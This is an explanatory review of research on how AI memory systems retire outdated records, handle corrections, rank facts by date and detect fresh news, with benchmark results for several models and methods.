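Supersession means marking an older record as replaced by a newer one without deleting it. Yadav's system, MemStrata, does this with a rule that doesn't use similarity. It instructs a language model to turn each incoming statement into a subject, a relation and an object, keeping the value that might change out of the subject. For example, "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds in this project's config.toml" becomes (the SESSION_TIMEOUT setting in config.toml, is, 1800 seconds).

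The software then looks for a current record with the same subject and relation. If there is none, it stores the new fact. If there is one with the same object, the statement is a repeat. If the object is different, the software adds an end date to the old record, links it to its replacement and stores the new fact as current. Later searches skip any record with an end date. SodaMem checks the subject and relation in much the same way.

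Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 short scenarios about software, covering renamed functions, changed settings, new version numbers and reorganised programming interfaces. In each one, the system reads a statement, then the same statement with a different value, and then a question about the current value. Neither statement contains a date or a word such as "old" or "new". MemStrata answered between 95% and 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of scenario. Plain retrieval, which stores everything and returns the most similar statements, answered 20% to 43% correctly. Using a language model to reorder the results raised the highest score only to 47%.

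Much of this gap arose because the model often declined to choose when plain retrieval returned two different values for the same setting. In another run, Yadav required an answer every time, and plain retrieval's accuracy rose to between 63% and 85%. It gave the superseded value in 15% to 40% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for MemStrata. The 15% figure was for version numbers, where the model could guess that the higher number was newer.

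The rule itself accounts for the improvement. MemStrata's average accuracy on the changing facts fell from 99% to 33% when supersession was switched off and almost everything else was left unchanged. The rule also did little harm to accuracy on facts that hadn't changed. MemStrata answered 82% of 50 questions about a software project correctly, compared with 86% for plain retrieval, and both scored 30% on 30 questions about a long dialogue.

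These are small tests by the system's own developer, and a single model with 7 billion weights answered all the questions. For news, the more serious limit is that the statements came from templates. The rule cleanly retired the old value in about 97% of the scenarios on changed code, but when Yadav put the changing fact into ordinary prose, the model produced reliable triples in only about 44% of cases. MemStrata then answered 62% of the questions correctly, while retrieval with reordering answered 74%. Yadav left this test out of the main results because it measures extraction more than the rule, but newspaper articles are much closer to that prose than to the templated statements.

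Yadav also concludes that plain retrieval "by construction" can't avoid returning outdated facts. This is true of the test, which gave the model no dates, but a store of news records would normally include dates.

### What an outdated record does to the answer

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests what happens with and without dates. It uses 892 real facts, such as which team an athlete plays for or who heads a government, that changed between 2010 and 2020 according to the public database Wikidata. The statements enter a store in chronological order, and each question is about the current value. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, a search by embedding similarity ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

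Murshed isolated the effect of keeping old records by comparing two memories, one that overwrote older versions of a statement and one that kept them all. Both returned the same statement first for every question, and it was current in 99% of cases. The memory that kept everything usually also returned older versions lower in its five results. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the overwriting memory and 32.7% with the other. The larger GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%.

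Murshed then showed the models the year of each statement, and the gap almost disappeared. Qwen2.5 scored 98.3% with both memories, and GLM-4.6 scored 97.2% and 95.7%. So if every statement has a reliable date, showing the date to the model works about as well as retiring the old records. Plain retrieval might also have done much better in Yadav's tests if the statements had included dates. Retiring records is still useful when the dates are unreliable or the memory doesn't return them, and it keeps the store smaller.

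But knowing the order of events isn't always enough. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher number means a newer statement, which replaces any older one it conflicts with. They used 74 questions for which the history contained both an outdated and a current answer. In one condition, the model saw the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, which kept the amount of text about the same.

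Qwen2.5 7B and the newer Qwen3 14B both answered all 74 questions correctly without the outdated statement. When it was included, their accuracy fell to 44.6% and 87.8%, respectively. In all 50 of their errors, the models gave the outdated answer. In a separate test of 100 questions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on evidence from search results rose from 64 to 512 tokens, although the results always included the current statement.

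Some of these errors probably occur because the updates in this collection are invented and often false. For example, the collection first gives the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* as Pierre Beaumarchais, which is true, and later as Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training rather than on the older record. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

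News memories have the same difficulty in a milder form. A model that finished training before Thursday may have learned the old minister's name from thousands of articles. If the search returns both the old and new records, only the old one matches what the model learned in training. Both studies used open models, most of them fairly small, and the larger or newer model did better each time. The strongest models of 2026 may therefore make far fewer of these mistakes.

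### Asking a model to judge the conflict

An exact comparison misses a contradiction if one record has the relation "death toll" and the other has "killed". Zep, a commercial memory service, uses a language model to find contradictions instead. Its engine, Graphiti, gives each fact four dates, two for valid time and two for record time (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). When a new fact arrives, Graphiti finds related facts in the graph, and the model checks whether the new fact contradicts any of them. If it does and their valid times overlap, Graphiti ends the old fact's valid time when the new fact's begins. The newer information always takes priority. The old fact stays in the graph, and Zep advertises that users can query the state of the graph at any point in time.

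Rasmussen and colleagues, who work at Zep, tested its memory system on conversations of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o correctly answered 78.2% of the questions about facts that the user had updated when it had the whole conversation in its context window, and 83.3% when it had only the roughly 1,600 tokens that Zep selected. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 76.9% with the whole conversation to 74.4% with Zep's selection. The researchers suggest that weaker models may need more help to understand Zep's dates.

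Murshed ran Graphiti on 329 statements about 150 of the StaleBench facts, with Qwen2.5 14B as the judge. A new value replaced an old one 179 times in these statements, and Graphiti marked 157 facts as no longer valid. But its standard search still returned the invalid facts along with the valid ones. The current value came first for only 34.7% of the questions, compared with 46.0% for a plain embedding search of the same statements. When Murshed moved the facts that Graphiti had not marked as invalid to the top of the results, Graphiti's figure rose to 83.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. Graphiti has a filter for validity, but its standard search doesn't apply it.

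Mem0 also used to have a judging step, in which a model decided whether each new statement should add, update or delete a record. Release 0.1.118 has this step, but in release 2.0.11 the step that reads new material can only add records. Murshed gave both releases a statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and then one that he rides for TotalEnergies. The older release kept only the record of the current team, while the newer one kept both and ranked the former team first. On the 150 facts, the newer release turned 329 statements into 857 records. The difference in final answers was still modest, with 72.0% correct for the older release and 62.7% for the newer one.

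Letting a model delete records is riskier than letting it only add end dates. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6 as the model, 98.0% of answers were correct. Qwen2.5 14B sometimes deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention, and for 13% of the questions the search no longer returned any version of the fact. Marking old records as invalid avoids this loss. Murshed found that marking was exactly as accurate as overwriting when the software could reliably match statements about the same fact, although marking left about twice as many records in the store.

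### Recognising the same fact under another name

Both the rule and the judge depend on recognising that two statements are about the same thing. In most of the StaleBench tests described so far, every statement gives the person's full name. Murshed also ran a version in which only the first statement about each fact had to give the full name, and later ones used shorter forms where possible, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard.

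A memory that matched statements by exact name, from a list of known names, had put the current value first for 97.2% of the questions. With the shortened names, that fell to 16.9%. The memory couldn't match "Ebrard" to the earlier record, so it stored the new post separately and left the old record in place. Even perfect matching would have reached only 82.7%, because short names also make the search harder. A simple comparison of letter sequences with the list of full names recovered most of the loss, raising the figure to 71.4%.

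Asking a language model to do the matching worked less well. For each new statement, GLM-4.6 was given the four most similar records and had to choose the one about the same fact, if there was one. With shortened names, the memory then put the current value first for 45.9% of the questions. The right record was among the four in 86% of the cases where one existed, so the search caused few of the errors. The model too often treated two versions of the same fact as separate facts. The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because it had no list of names and Murshed tried only one prompt.

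Newspapers shorten names in almost every article, so a news memory needs a good list of people, organisations and ships, with their alternative names, before it can retire records reliably. The list also has to grow with the news. When Murshed made the list about six times as long, the letter comparison fell another 17 points behind perfect matching, because there were more similar names to confuse.

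### New information that never mentions the old

An article can make a record obsolete without contradicting anything in it. Suppose the store records that the transport minister, identified by name, will present the accident report in March. The minister's resignation on Thursday makes this very unlikely, but the article about the resignation may not mention the report. The records of the presentation and the resignation also have different relations, so the supersession rule doesn't compare them.

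Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict and built a benchmark of 400 scenarios to test it. Let $v_o(a)$ be an old belief about some attribute $a$, such as how a person travels to work, and let $m_n$ be a new message. The conflict is implicit if the message, together with general knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, implies that the belief no longer holds,

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a),$$

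and nobody has said so explicitly. In some scenarios both messages concern the same attribute. A user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up the utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the others, a change in one attribute affects another. A user who cycles to work every day says months later that they have broken a leg.

Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed the two messages in long histories of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens. They then used three kinds of prompts. The first is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a bicycle maintenance plan that contains a false assumption, "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request for help with this week's commute that mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

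The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In each pair, the first figure is for conflicts within one attribute, and the second is for changes that affect another attribute.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
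| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, usually accepted a false assumption, including in cases where it could identify the old belief as outdated when asked directly. A user of a news agent could easily make the same kind of assumption by asking what the minister plans to say in March.

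Of the existing memory systems tested with GPT-4o mini, only LightMem beat the model without one. Chao and colleagues examined where LightMem went wrong. When a new message made an old record outdated, LightMem found that record among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases. It classified the record as needing an update in only 3.3% of those cases. In the rest, the outdated record stayed in the store with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

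CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, looks for affected records more actively. It files every record under a fixed set of topics, such as health, location and routine. When a message reports a change, a model works out which other topics it could affect. It then reviews the records under those topics and decides whether to keep, retire or replace each one, or to mark the current state as unknown. After the broken leg, for example, it would check the records on commuting as well as health. When answering, the system treats only active records as current.

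This raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model. The average gain was largest on questions with a false assumption and almost as large on direct questions. CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. The comparison also somewhat favours CUPMem, because the same people designed both the benchmark and the system. They fixed the system's topics before the evaluation, and those topics cover personal life. A news memory would need a scheme that connects ministers with inquiries, ships with timetables and companies with their subsidiaries, and no scheme fixed in advance could include every connection.

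Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one example, the user has got used to life in Portland and later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, "driven indoors by relentless dry heat". The benchmark counts the belief that the user lives in Portland as invalid, but someone on holiday could say the same thing. An agent that retired records this readily would sometimes retire true ones. In a news archive, it would be safer to mark the minister's presentation as doubtful than as cancelled.

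### When the newest report is wrong

MemStrata and Zep both treat a contradiction as a change, in which the old value was true until the new one replaced it. This is right for the change of minister but wrong for the corrected death toll. Whether Zep records a correction properly can depend on the tense of a single sentence, because it instructs the model to use the date of the message for a fact in the present tense. If Wednesday's article says "The toll is 17", the new record is valid from Wednesday, and the software ends the old one on Wednesday too. The store then records that the accident had killed 19 people until Wednesday and 17 from then on. If the article instead says "The accident killed 17 people on Monday", both records start on Monday, and the old one is correctly left valid for no time at all.

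MemStrata doesn't yet use real dates. It treats the order in which facts arrive as the order in which they became true, but news can arrive out of order. Suppose a weekly magazine that went to press on Tuesday appears on Friday and gives the toll as 19. A rule that always keeps the latest arrival would replace the correct figure with the old, wrong one.

Murshed simulated late reports by letting the outdated version of some facts arrive after the current one. Without late reports, the memory that overwrote records by exact name put the current value first for 97.2% of the questions. This fell to 87.5% when a tenth of the facts had a late report and to 48.6% when half of them did. The error is also hard to notice, because the store then contains nothing that conflicts with the wrong value.

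Murshed's remedy is to overwrite a record only if the new statement has a later date. This kept accuracy at 97.2% however many late reports there were, but the dates in StaleBench are the years in which the facts held. A rule that compared publication dates would still restore the toll of 19, because the magazine's date is Friday, which is later than Wednesday. The rule would have to use Tuesday, when the magazine's figure was current, and articles often don't give that date. *MemTxn* (2026), which describes another memory system that prefers the latest version, says that such a rule only applies an order and doesn't establish what is true.

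Storing the reason for a correction helps. If Wednesday's record notes that the agency had counted two people twice, an agent that reads Friday's 19 can recognise the known mistake. But the agent can't reject a figure just because it was corrected earlier. If two injured passengers die in hospital on Friday, the toll does rise to 19. The agent has to check whether the new article reports further deaths or only repeats the old number.

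StaleBench leaves out corrections that name an earlier statement as wrong, so its results don't show how well any system handles them. *MemConflict* (2026), another benchmark, scores true updates separately from claims that merely conflict. When claims merely conflict, the software can also store both without choosing between them. *MoM* (2026) used two reports that gave different locations for the same object, with no indication of which was newer or more reliable. A later check established the object's location. One system stored both locations as contested, then recorded the result of the check. It answered correctly after the check in 97.9% of 140 trials. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of the graphs and was right 39.3% of the time after the check. A store that kept all the text and left the model to compare the reports each time was right in 57.1%.

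With the contested approach, the agent would store the magazine's toll of 19 alongside Wednesday's figure of 17 without marking either as out of date. Until an official list of victims appears, it could give the toll as 17, explain the double counting, and mention that a magazine published on Friday still reported 19.

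## Finding current facts and revising conclusions drawn from old ones

Marking old records as replaced keeps outdated facts out of the search results, but only where the software detected the replacement. The search can also take dates into account, so that a question about this week tends to bring up this week's records.

### Scoring records by meaning and date

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, describe a system called Chronos that searches this way. A model first picks out the people and things that the question mentions and the period it asks about. The software then searches for each of these names $q$ and gives every record $m$ the score

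$$\text{score}(m) = a \cdot \text{sim}(q,m) + (1-a)\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of days between the record's date and the nearest end of the period, or zero if the date is within the period. The decay constant $\tau$ sets how quickly a record's score falls as $\Delta$ grows, and $a$ is the weight on similarity.

If $a = 0.7$ and $\tau = 30$ days, a record with a similarity of 0.82 that lies 60 days outside the period scores $0.7 \times 0.82 + 0.3 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.61$. A record with a similarity of 0.80 inside the period scores $0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86$. Ranking by similarity alone would have put the first record slightly ahead.

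The same formula can rank old facts too low even when they still hold. With these settings, a record's date can raise its score by as much as 0.3, enough to offset a similarity that is 0.43 lower. A vaguely related article from this week can therefore outrank an exact answer from last year. If the transport minister took office two years ago, the date of the appointment record adds almost nothing to its score when someone asks who was minister on Tuesday.

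In Liu and colleagues' data, for example, Elon Musk became the world's richest person again on 8 June 2024, and Larry Ellison overtook him on 10 September 2025. If someone asks who was the richest on 20 August 2025, the correct record, Musk's, is 438 days from that date, and Ellison's is only 21. Even with the gentler settings that Liu and colleagues chose, $a = 0.75$ and $\tau = 180$ days, the date adds 0.02 to Musk's score and 0.22 to Ellison's. The two records have nearly the same wording, so Ellison's would probably rank higher. Chronos passes four records to the model, so Musk's would probably still be included, and the model could use the dates to rule out Ellison's as too late.

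Chronos gives each fact a single date. A store that records valid times could instead measure distance from the whole period in which a fact was true. Musk's record would then have a distance of zero, provided the end dates were reliable.

The way the score measures similarity matters too. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,350 questions about one day's news in March 2025 and tested several search methods. Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given three results from a keyword search of that day's articles, and 77.7% when given three from an embedding search. When the search covered ten days of news, the figures fell to 91.2% and 68.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that keyword search did better because names and specific phrases favour exact matching, and because their embedding models had been trained on other kinds of text. A news memory should probably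 not rely on embeddings alone.

### Putting the facts on a timeline

After the search, Chronos arranges the results in a timeline, which is the first stage of what Liu and colleagues call an Event Evolution Graph. The model adds relevant events from memory that happened before its knowledge cutoff. It then looks for gaps and either fills them from memory or writes another search query. The software then links all the facts about each person or thing into a separate chain, and the model answers from both the timeline and the chains.

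In one example, the question is which company's rising share price made Musk lose his position as the richest person on 10 September 2025. The search finds that Ellison became the richest person that day and that Oracle's shares reached $328, but neither fact connects Ellison with Oracle. The model adds that Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977, and answers "Oracle". The date formula would have given a record from 1977 a score close to zero, so this step can recover some of the old facts that the search ranks low. However, it also lets the model add outdated beliefs to the timeline alongside the retrieved news.

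Liu and colleagues measured the value of each part of Chronos by removing it. They used GPT-4o and the same questions as in their comparison with methods that train the model. The full system correctly answered 71.2% of the questions that combined several sources. Accuracy fell to 59.3% without dates in the search score and to 50.9% without the separate chains. There were only 59 such questions, so the drops were 7 and 12 answers. Removing the step in which the model recalls earlier events raised accuracy on recent events by about one point but lowered accuracy on events before 2024 from 64.0% to 6.3%. That drop is so steep because the final instruction forbids the model to use anything that isn't on the timeline.

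The system also had an easier job than a news agent would. It searched 513 short, dated statements instead of articles.

### When nothing prompts a search

Better search results don't help a model that doesn't search. The Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy is closed until October 2027. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about the museum's status, and the model found the closure and suggested alternatives. When they asked instead for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, the model recommended the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open.

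The researchers then tested eight models on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' announced knowledge cutoffs. Each event had a direct question and an indirect one. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, the direct question was whether he is alive, and the indirect one was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. They kept an indirect question only if the model, with search switched off, suggested the person in all three of its attempts.

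With the developers' own search tools and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered every direct question about a death correctly and avoided recommending the dead person in 92% of indirect questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% and 87.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.5% and 69%. The median gap between the two kinds of question was 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. For people who had left office, the gaps were 15.0 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change. The researchers selected requests for which the model already favoured the outdated answer, so ordinary requests would go wrong less often.

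All the models also had the same search tool, which logged every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three quarters of the failures involving deaths came from runs with no search that could have revealed the death. Opus 4.7 ran no searches for 68% of these requests at low effort. When it ran at least two searches, it was right 79% of the time.

A memory of the news could help here, but searching it with only the user's request won't work, because a request about a foreword doesn't resemble an obituary. The software would have to look up each name in its draft answer before showing the answer to the user. Even that may not be enough. In an example from Phukan and colleagues, a user wants to go on safari next month, but a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. The reserve is still open, so an agent that checks only whether it is open will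 still recommend it.

### When a report contradicts what the model learned

Models mostly follow the text they are given. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models that turn supplied data into prose, using true, altered and fictional versions of Czech and Slovak local facts. Kimi K3, the grader that agreed best with human graders, scored the prose based on altered facts only 0.05 points lower on a 1 to 5 scale than the prose based on true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, the difference was three to four times as large, but still no more than 0.2 points. However, a model probably has weaker beliefs about local matters in Slovakia than about who governs a large country.

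Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found similar results with real news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. In February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports. In 123 of the 1,497 errors they classified, the chatbot had found evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. These cases made up about 1% of all answers. This happened most with Gemini 3 Pro, in 21% of its errors.

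Models behave differently when the task is to decide whether a claim is true. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) describes a system that learns from a stream of claims and uses other language models to judge which ones to let in. The judges rejected 94% to 96% of lies about facts they already had, but they also rejected 60% to 70% of true updates to those facts, even when the updates came with a source. Both kinds of claim contradict the judge's existing information. A news memory that used a model to check whether each new claim was plausible would keep out many planted falsehoods, but it could well reject true changes such as the minister's resignation.

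Sometimes a model classifies a report of a real event as fake. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a genuine video about a construction accident in which a steel bar impaled someone. A model that assessed only the video's content labeled it fake on the grounds that such an injury was "highly improbable".

Searching for evidence doesn't fully solve this, because a model can treat a lack of reports as proof that nothing happened. A lack of reports is strong evidence only if reports should have appeared by the time of the search. In the same study, a model that found no credible reports of an asteroid hitting the moon correctly concluded that the video was fake. News outlets around the world would have covered such an impact. But a construction accident may appear only in a local paper, and a search in the first half hour after the ferry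 accident might find nothing.

### How well models answer questions about fresh news

In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) measured how much search helps models answer questions about recent events. They took events from Wikipedia's current events pages and collected about five articles on each. GPT-5.1 then wrote questions that could only be answered by combining articles. The main test has 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages.

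No model scored above 21.5% without internet access. With it, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 84.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82.0% and GPT-5.2 74.0%, while the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.0%. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.2's score rose to 90.0% with OpenAI's search service, but Sonnet 4.5's fell to 40.0% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues couldn't see enough of either service to explain why.

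Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports newer models' results on 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions. Using the same search service, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored between 79% and 85%. By then the events were 8 to 16 months old, and GPT-5.6 Terra could answer half the questions without searching, so this was no longer a test of fresh news.

Accuracy varied more by topic than by model. It was 88.1% on sports and 74.6% on disasters and accidents, the lowest of any category. Braintrust notes that questions about disasters often ask for casualty figures, which change as the story develops and differ between sources. The ferry's death toll is one such figure. LiveNewsBench tries to leave out questions whose answers may change, so its scores probably overstate how well models handle a developing story.

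Suzgun and colleagues tested much fresher news, usually within 24 hours of publication. Their questions came from the BBC's services in six languages, and each had five answer options.

| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

When the researchers repeated the test on another day, average accuracy was 87% with the answer options and about 71% without them. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English sources that gave different details.

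More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a different source with different details. OKBench supports the view that finding the article is the hard part, since most models with more than about 4 billion weights answered 90% to 95% of its questions correctly when Li and colleagues gave them the right article.

Questions that contain a mistake are much harder. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions. For example, one report described the nine victims of an avalanche, and the altered question asked about the six survivors. They also added "insufficient information" as a sixth option. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Someone who last read about the ferry on Tuesday might make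 two such errors by asking how the collision killed 19 people. All four chatbots now have successors, which may do better.

### Decisions made before the news arrived

Suppose a user asks the agent on Monday to book Saturday's crossing on a sister ship of the ferry in the accident. According to the reports, a collision caused the accident, which suggests nothing wrong with the other ship, so the agent books the crossing. On Wednesday investigators blame an engine fire. The agent correctly retires the old cause and stores the new one, but the booking stands because nothing connects the new record to Monday's decision.

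Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, study this problem. They define a decision by six times: when someone wrote the evidence, when the agent last verified it, when the agent decided, the deadline for changing the decision, when the action takes place, and when its outcome becomes known. Let $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$ be the time from the last verification to the decision, and $\Delta_{\text{act}}$ the time from the decision to the action. If a fact changes at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability that it still holds at the time of the action is

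$$e^{-\lambda(\Delta_{\text{fresh}} + \Delta_{\text{act}})} \le e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{act}}}.$$

Fresher evidence can reduce $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$ to zero but can't reduce $\Delta_{\text{act}}$. If a fact changes once every 30 days on average and the action is three days away, the probability that the fact will still be true at that point is at most $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. For a plan that depends on five such facts, each changing independently, the probability that all five will still be true is at most 61%. Only news that arrives after the decision can raise these probabilities.

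Their remedy is a decision ledger. When the agent decides, it stores the chosen option, the alternatives, the evidence, the deadline and a file of background facts. The model also writes three to eight "watch conditions", which describe events that would spoil the plan. For the crossing, one might be an engine fault on ships of the same class. Software compares each news item with all the open decisions and attaches it to the three that match best. At the deadline, the model reads whatever has arrived and keeps or changes the decision. If nothing has arrived, the decision stands and the model doesn't need to run.

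Two things can go wrong: the news may not reach the decision, or the model may misjudge it. Let $\pi$ be the share of decisions that should change and $\rho$ the probability that the decisive news reaches such a decision. The model changes it with probability $S$ if the news arrives and $L$ if it doesn't, and it correctly keeps a decision that should stand with probability $K$. The share of correct final decisions is then

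$$A = (1-\pi)K + \pi\,[\rho S + (1-\rho)L].$$

With no news after the decision, the agent never changes anything, so $A = 1 - \pi$ however good the model is.

Merimi and colleagues tested the ledger on invented decisions and notices, so they knew every right answer. In the hardest of three sets, 64 of 128 decisions should change. The decisive notice sometimes names the chosen option, but in other cases it refers only to something that option depends on. In one case, the agent picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works at a substation, without mentioning that the substation supplies the restaurant's district. The table gives the percentage of decisive notices that reached the right decision and the percentage of final decisions that were correct.

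| How the software matched notices to decisions | Notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notices sent | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Name of the chosen option | 25 | 62.5 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Keywords in the decision | 62 | 78.9 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, including all background facts | 100 | 93.0 | 61.7 | 54.7 |
| Keywords, including watch conditions | 92 | 91.4 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
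| Every notice to every open decision | 100 | 91.4 | 56.2 | 56.2 |

Once a decisive notice arrived, all three models changed the decision in more than 90% of cases. The weaker models did badly because they also changed decisions that should have stood. Watch conditions help by attaching fewer misleading notices to decisions. They attached only 20 of 96, while matching against all the background facts attached 89. Claude did about equally well with either method. Claude wrote the watch conditions for every model in this set, so a weaker model that had to write its own might benefit less.

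Most of the remaining mistakes were about timing. When the researchers delivered only related notices, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every plan where the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude kept all of them. A simple rule can do part of the timing check. In another set, discarding notices about disruptions that would start after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, although with 75 decisions the gain could be due to chance.

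Real news would be harder to connect to the decisions it affects. The ledger can follow a chain from a substation to a restaurant only if the agent recorded that chain when it chose the restaurant. The invented background files always contained the necessary link, but an agent that booked the crossing on Monday would have had little reason to look up who made the ship's engines. The ledger also treats every notice as true, so a false report of an engine fault could cancel Saturday's crossing as easily as a true report. Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying the source and, for consequential decisions, asking the user first.

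## Training the news into the model itself

The methods described so far don't change the model's weights, so a stored record can affect an answer only if the software adds it to the model's input. A request for an itinerary in Normandy may not trigger a search that would find the museum's closure. A model trained on news of the closure might leave the museum out without looking anything up. But the same weights also store everything else the model has learned, so training it on one event can disturb what it learned about others.

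### Continued training on new text

The most direct method is to resume the original training with text from after the knowledge cutoff. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They used 6 billion tokens of educational web pages, mostly from March 2024 to June 2025, and tested the models on questions drawn from daily news.

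OLMo 2 7B improved the most. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, the training turned 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 12.2 points. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 16.0% and 14.2%, a net gain of about 2 points. Across all settings, the models lost roughly 6 correct answers for every 10 they gained. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since a model that guesses on true-or-false questions will switch answers in both directions.

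The models largely kept their general ability. Each model's average over 13 standard tests stayed within one point of its earlier score, and the largest drop on any single test was six points. However, only 30% to 40% of the pages had addresses that were new to the web crawl, so the models were also training again on older material. A developer training a model on each day's news would need to mix in older text to provide that repetition.

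The training ran on a single machine with eight H200 graphics processors and took much less computation than training a model from scratch. But developers normally train a model further to follow instructions before they release it, and Öncel and colleagues recommend adding new text before that stage. Each update would then require repeating the instruction training too.

### Learning a small set of articles thoroughly

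Models learn much more from an article if they see its content in many forms. In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught a language model the contents of 128 Japanese news articles on culture and entertainment, published after the model's knowledge cutoff. In each round of training, another model wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs for every article. The target model trained on the paraphrases, then on the question-answer pairs, and finally on comparisons between the correct answers and its own. Its accuracy on newly written questions rose from 2% to 54% after one round, and to 82% at best.

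This doesn't scale easily to a daily newspaper archive. The news collection in *FutureSim* grew by about 2,800 articles a day, so each round would require 560,000 paraphrases and 140,000 question-answer pairs.

The strongest result on recent dated text comes from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, about 200,000 tokens in total. In their method, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher has the relevant material $c$ in its context window, while the student has only the question $x$. The student writes an answer $y$, and training reduces

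$$\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $D$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The student learns to answer as if it had the material in front of it. Because it practises on its own answers, training corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

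| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Continued training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on question-answer pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions don't name a particular disaster. For example, one is which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. Self-distillation did almost as well as a search that always finds the right article, which no real search does. It took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as ordinary training on question-answer pairs.

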